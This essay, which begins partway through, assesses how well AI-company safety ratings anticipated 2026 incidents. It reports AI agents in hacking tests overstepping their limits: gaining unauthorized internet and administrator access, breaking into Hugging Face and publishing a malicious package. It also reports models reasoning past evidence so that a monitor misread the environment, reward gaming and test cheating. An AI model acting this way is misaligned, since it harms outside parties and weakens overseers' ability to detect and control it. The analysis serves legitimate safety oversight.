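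The investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover its safeguards or its response. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's own technical report and blog post.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders in charge of incident response did not learn how significant this was |
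| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | A second alert followed an outage, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
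| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Had not yet connected it to its own tests |
| July 19–21 | A third alert led OpenAI to the agents | Began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and made its role public |

#### Was the risk on OpenAI's list?

OpenAI already tracked cyberattacks, and its framework lists models that undermine safeguards as one of several autonomy risks. SaferAI gave OpenAI 63% for handling known risks, the highest score of the twelve companies. OpenAI had also studied cheating on tests for years.

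The route to harm was less familiar, and OpenAI seems not to have expected agents in separate tests to find each other, pool their work and attack another company. A new route to a listed harm counts as an unknown risk, and SaferAI had scored OpenAI 0% on commitment to searching for such risks.

This looks like only a small success for the rating. Most companies had the same 0%, so the score didn't distinguish OpenAI from them. A dedicated search might not have helped either, because searchers would probably have run the model with its safeguards off, in an environment much like the one that failed.

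#### Noticing and responding

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before an alert led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Its monitoring raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, but staff who had connected the alert to the test decided to let the test run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

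OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

SaferAI had given OpenAI 43% for monitoring its safeguards, tied with Anthropic for the highest score, and 50% for escalation. The escalation score looks about right in hindsight. Written procedure seems to have mattered, since OpenAI is responding with clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a test. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, whereas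 on June 27 the test kept running because nobody saw a reason to stop it.

FLI's most relevant advice to OpenAI was to evaluate the risks of internal use before using a model widely within the company. That wouldn't have prevented this incident, which happened during an evaluation. Both raters reward elicitation, and SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for it. Elicitation is worth rewarding, but it often means running a capable model with fewer safeguards, so a company that does it better needs a stronger sandbox. SaferAI does score containment, but mainly as protection against people stealing a model or the model copying itself out, and an agent can attack another company without either happening.

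### Anthropic's test incidents

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left the internet connected, while the instructions told the models they had no internet access. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions that nobody had authorized.

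Anthropic didn't find the first three incidents through routine monitoring. According to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office, the company began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest incident known at that point, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The letter also says that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

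Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed and which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The biggest gap was in tests run by outside partners.

SaferAI had given Anthropic 75% for escalation, one of its best scores for handling failure. The escalation procedures didn't help, because nobody raised an alarm to trigger them. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of noticing a failure and a 90% chance of responding well once it does. It will handle 9% of its failures well, but averaging the two figures would give it 50%. SaferAI's weighted averages have this problem wherever one step depends on another.

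Outside testing had mixed results. Stelling and colleagues base 60% of the score for monitoring safeguards on outside checks, and the UK institute's discovery supports that choice. But the four incidents Anthropic found all happened in tests built by an outside partner. Raters' questions about external testers mostly concern expertise, independence and freedom to publish. After this summer, they might also ask whether the tester can keep the model contained.

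#### Had Anthropic seen this behavior before?

Anthropic found that its models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. It doesn't consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment, because it had described milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards. Only FLI counts those cards as evidence.

But Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show that the problems were this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Much as at OpenAI, a familiar kind of behavior occurred in new circumstances.

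Anthropic's first account of the incidents was also too favorable. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed they were attacking simulated targets. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. A reviewer grading Anthropic's response for FLI in early August would have had only the July account.

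FLI had recommended in July that Anthropic treat prevention as seriously as detection. That was good advice, since Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Anthropic's experiments also partly support the reviewers' doubts about monitoring. One of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Another kind of monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behavior.

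#### A filter that wasn't running

Anthropic disclosed a more ordinary failure in its August Risk Report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Biological weapons were on every list of dangers, and Anthropic had publicized this safeguard.

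SaferAI was scoring Anthropic's framework while those filters were off, and it could not have learned this from reading the framework. The disclosure came in a type of document that Anthropic introduced with version 3.0 of its policy, the same revision that dropped its pause commitment. A rater would have had good reason to mark the company down for that revision, but the revision also helped outsiders learn about the failure.

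### Pausing without a promise

SaferAI gave neither company more than 50% for its written hold policy, and FLI's reviewers criticized both for retreating. Both companies later paused some training.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Nolan (2026), and OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run when it published its account on August 26. Nolan calls Anthropic the second leading developer to reveal such a pause and says it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic itself describes a narrower pause, limited to the higher-risk environments in which those models train. Some of those environments were still paused on August 31. Anthropic also suspended hacking tests by outside partners.

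Two companies with low scores each stopped part of their training, so it would have been wrong to read the scores as a forecast that they never would. OpenAI says that its measures came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research", so its pause was more than a gesture. The episode also slightly weakens the argument that no company can realistically stop alone, since the two are direct competitors and had no binding agreement. But a pause of a few weeks is much easier to sustain than the open-ended halt that a strict pause commitment could require.

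The scores concern binding promises to stop before harm occurs, though, and both companies paused after outsiders had been harmed. Neither company's post attributes its pause to a rule in its safety framework, and each company decided for itself how much to stop and when to resume. The best time for OpenAI to stop was in late June, when the decision fell to on-call staff.

### What a few cases can't settle

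These incidents cannot validate or refute either rating, because they involve only two companies and the scores cover dozens of practices unrelated to the failures.

The two highest-rated companies had the worst publicized incidents, but this does not show the ratings are inverted. Two companies picked at random from the five that both SaferAI and FLI rate would be the top two one time in ten. There is also good reason to expect the worst publicized incidents to come from the top two, Anthropic and OpenAI. They have some of the most capable models and run demanding hacking tests. A company can report such incidents only if it looks for them, and both companies searched their records and published what they found.

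Whether a company's incidents become known depends heavily on whether it searches for them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records and found three incidents involving six test runs, or roughly one run per 23,500 records. It later widened the search to about 481 million records, including many unrelated to hacking, and confirmed seven runs in total. Without comparable searches at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's rate is high or low.

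The Future of Life Institute's low grades are also weak evidence that its ratings predicted the trouble. It gave both companies a D+ for Existential Safety, the domain that covers how developers control models used internally. Because D+ was the highest grade any company received there, a low grade would have seemed to predict an incident at any of them.

Stelling and colleagues write that raising scores could improve safety substantially "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but they don't claim to have shown that better frameworks lead to safer conduct. Testing that assumption would take scores for many companies at one date and a record of their later failures that doesn't depend on what each company chooses to disclose. Laws that require companies to report incidents could eventually supply part of that record, though twelve companies would still be a small sample.

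Gray Swan's tracker of model behavior, which dates from after the summer's incidents, is the nearest thing to an independent measure, and it agrees only partly with the ratings. iAfrica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for not cheating on tasks, and that Anthropic's two listed models cheated 4.1% of the time. This fits both companies' positions at the top of the ratings. But xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, less often than Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although FLI ranks Google DeepMind far above xAI. Google's models came first on resisting hidden instructions. The comparison is difficult partly because the tracker measures model behavior, which depends on training as well as on how carefully the company manages risk.

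### Do the scores reward writing over practice?

A common objection to framework ratings is that they measure how well a company writes. Anthropic's August post gives the objection some support, because it describes several precautions that a reader of its framework wouldn't have known about:

- In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on a model after seeing signs that it was learning to game its rewards.
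- In April it froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems.
- Also in April it began a push to strengthen security, which drew in about 150 product engineers from other work.

SaferAI would have given no credit for any of this. The freeze came about two months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so its conduct was in one respect more cautious than its new wording.

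Anthropic's post also supports SaferAI's answer that companies should write such practices down. In it, Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use too long. Outsiders learned about both the precautions and the lapses only when Anthropic chose to describe them. If the framework had required a freeze whenever the share of flawed environments passed a stated limit, outsiders could at least have asked whether Anthropic had followed the rule.

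xAI's missing model card was an easy failure to catch, because anyone could see that the document wasn't there. Most promises in a framework concern tests, monitoring and decisions that happen inside the company, where a broken promise may leave no public trace.

### Do the ratings change what companies do?

The Future of Life Institute says it wants the Index to put reputational pressure on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) that the industry had begun to take the Index more seriously. He noted that all five American companies except Meta now answered the survey, and gave Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress.

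Participation hasn't grown since. In July 2026 Meta answered and xAI didn't, so the count was still four of five. Overall, five companies answered in each edition, although the Index had grown from eight companies to nine.

The grades haven't improved either. Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in July 2026 than in December 2025, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Only Meta's score rose, from 1.10 to 1.32. Answering the survey could explain at most about a third of that gain, if reviewers weighted the indicators equally. The general decline doesn't support the claim that public grades improve conduct, but it doesn't prove that the Index has no effect. FLI added indicators between the editions, reviewers may have become stricter, and companies might have slipped further without the Index.

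Tegmark's whistleblower example is more persuasive than the averages because it is a specific change that outsiders can check, but Google could have had other reasons for it, including new laws. The posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic explain their responses to the summer's incidents don't mention either rating. Both companies had a more immediate reason to change than the ratings. Anthropic, which acted within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, says the disclosure prompted its investigation.

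Mistral, which came last in the Index, has given the clearest public reply. It objected that the Index penalizes open models. It also told Axios that a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on this because outsiders can examine them. The summer's incidents give some support to this argument, since they happened in closed tests of unreleased models and the public learned about them later. But open models still have to do well when outsiders examine them, and Gray Swan found that they were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. iAfrica gives no figures for Mistral's models.
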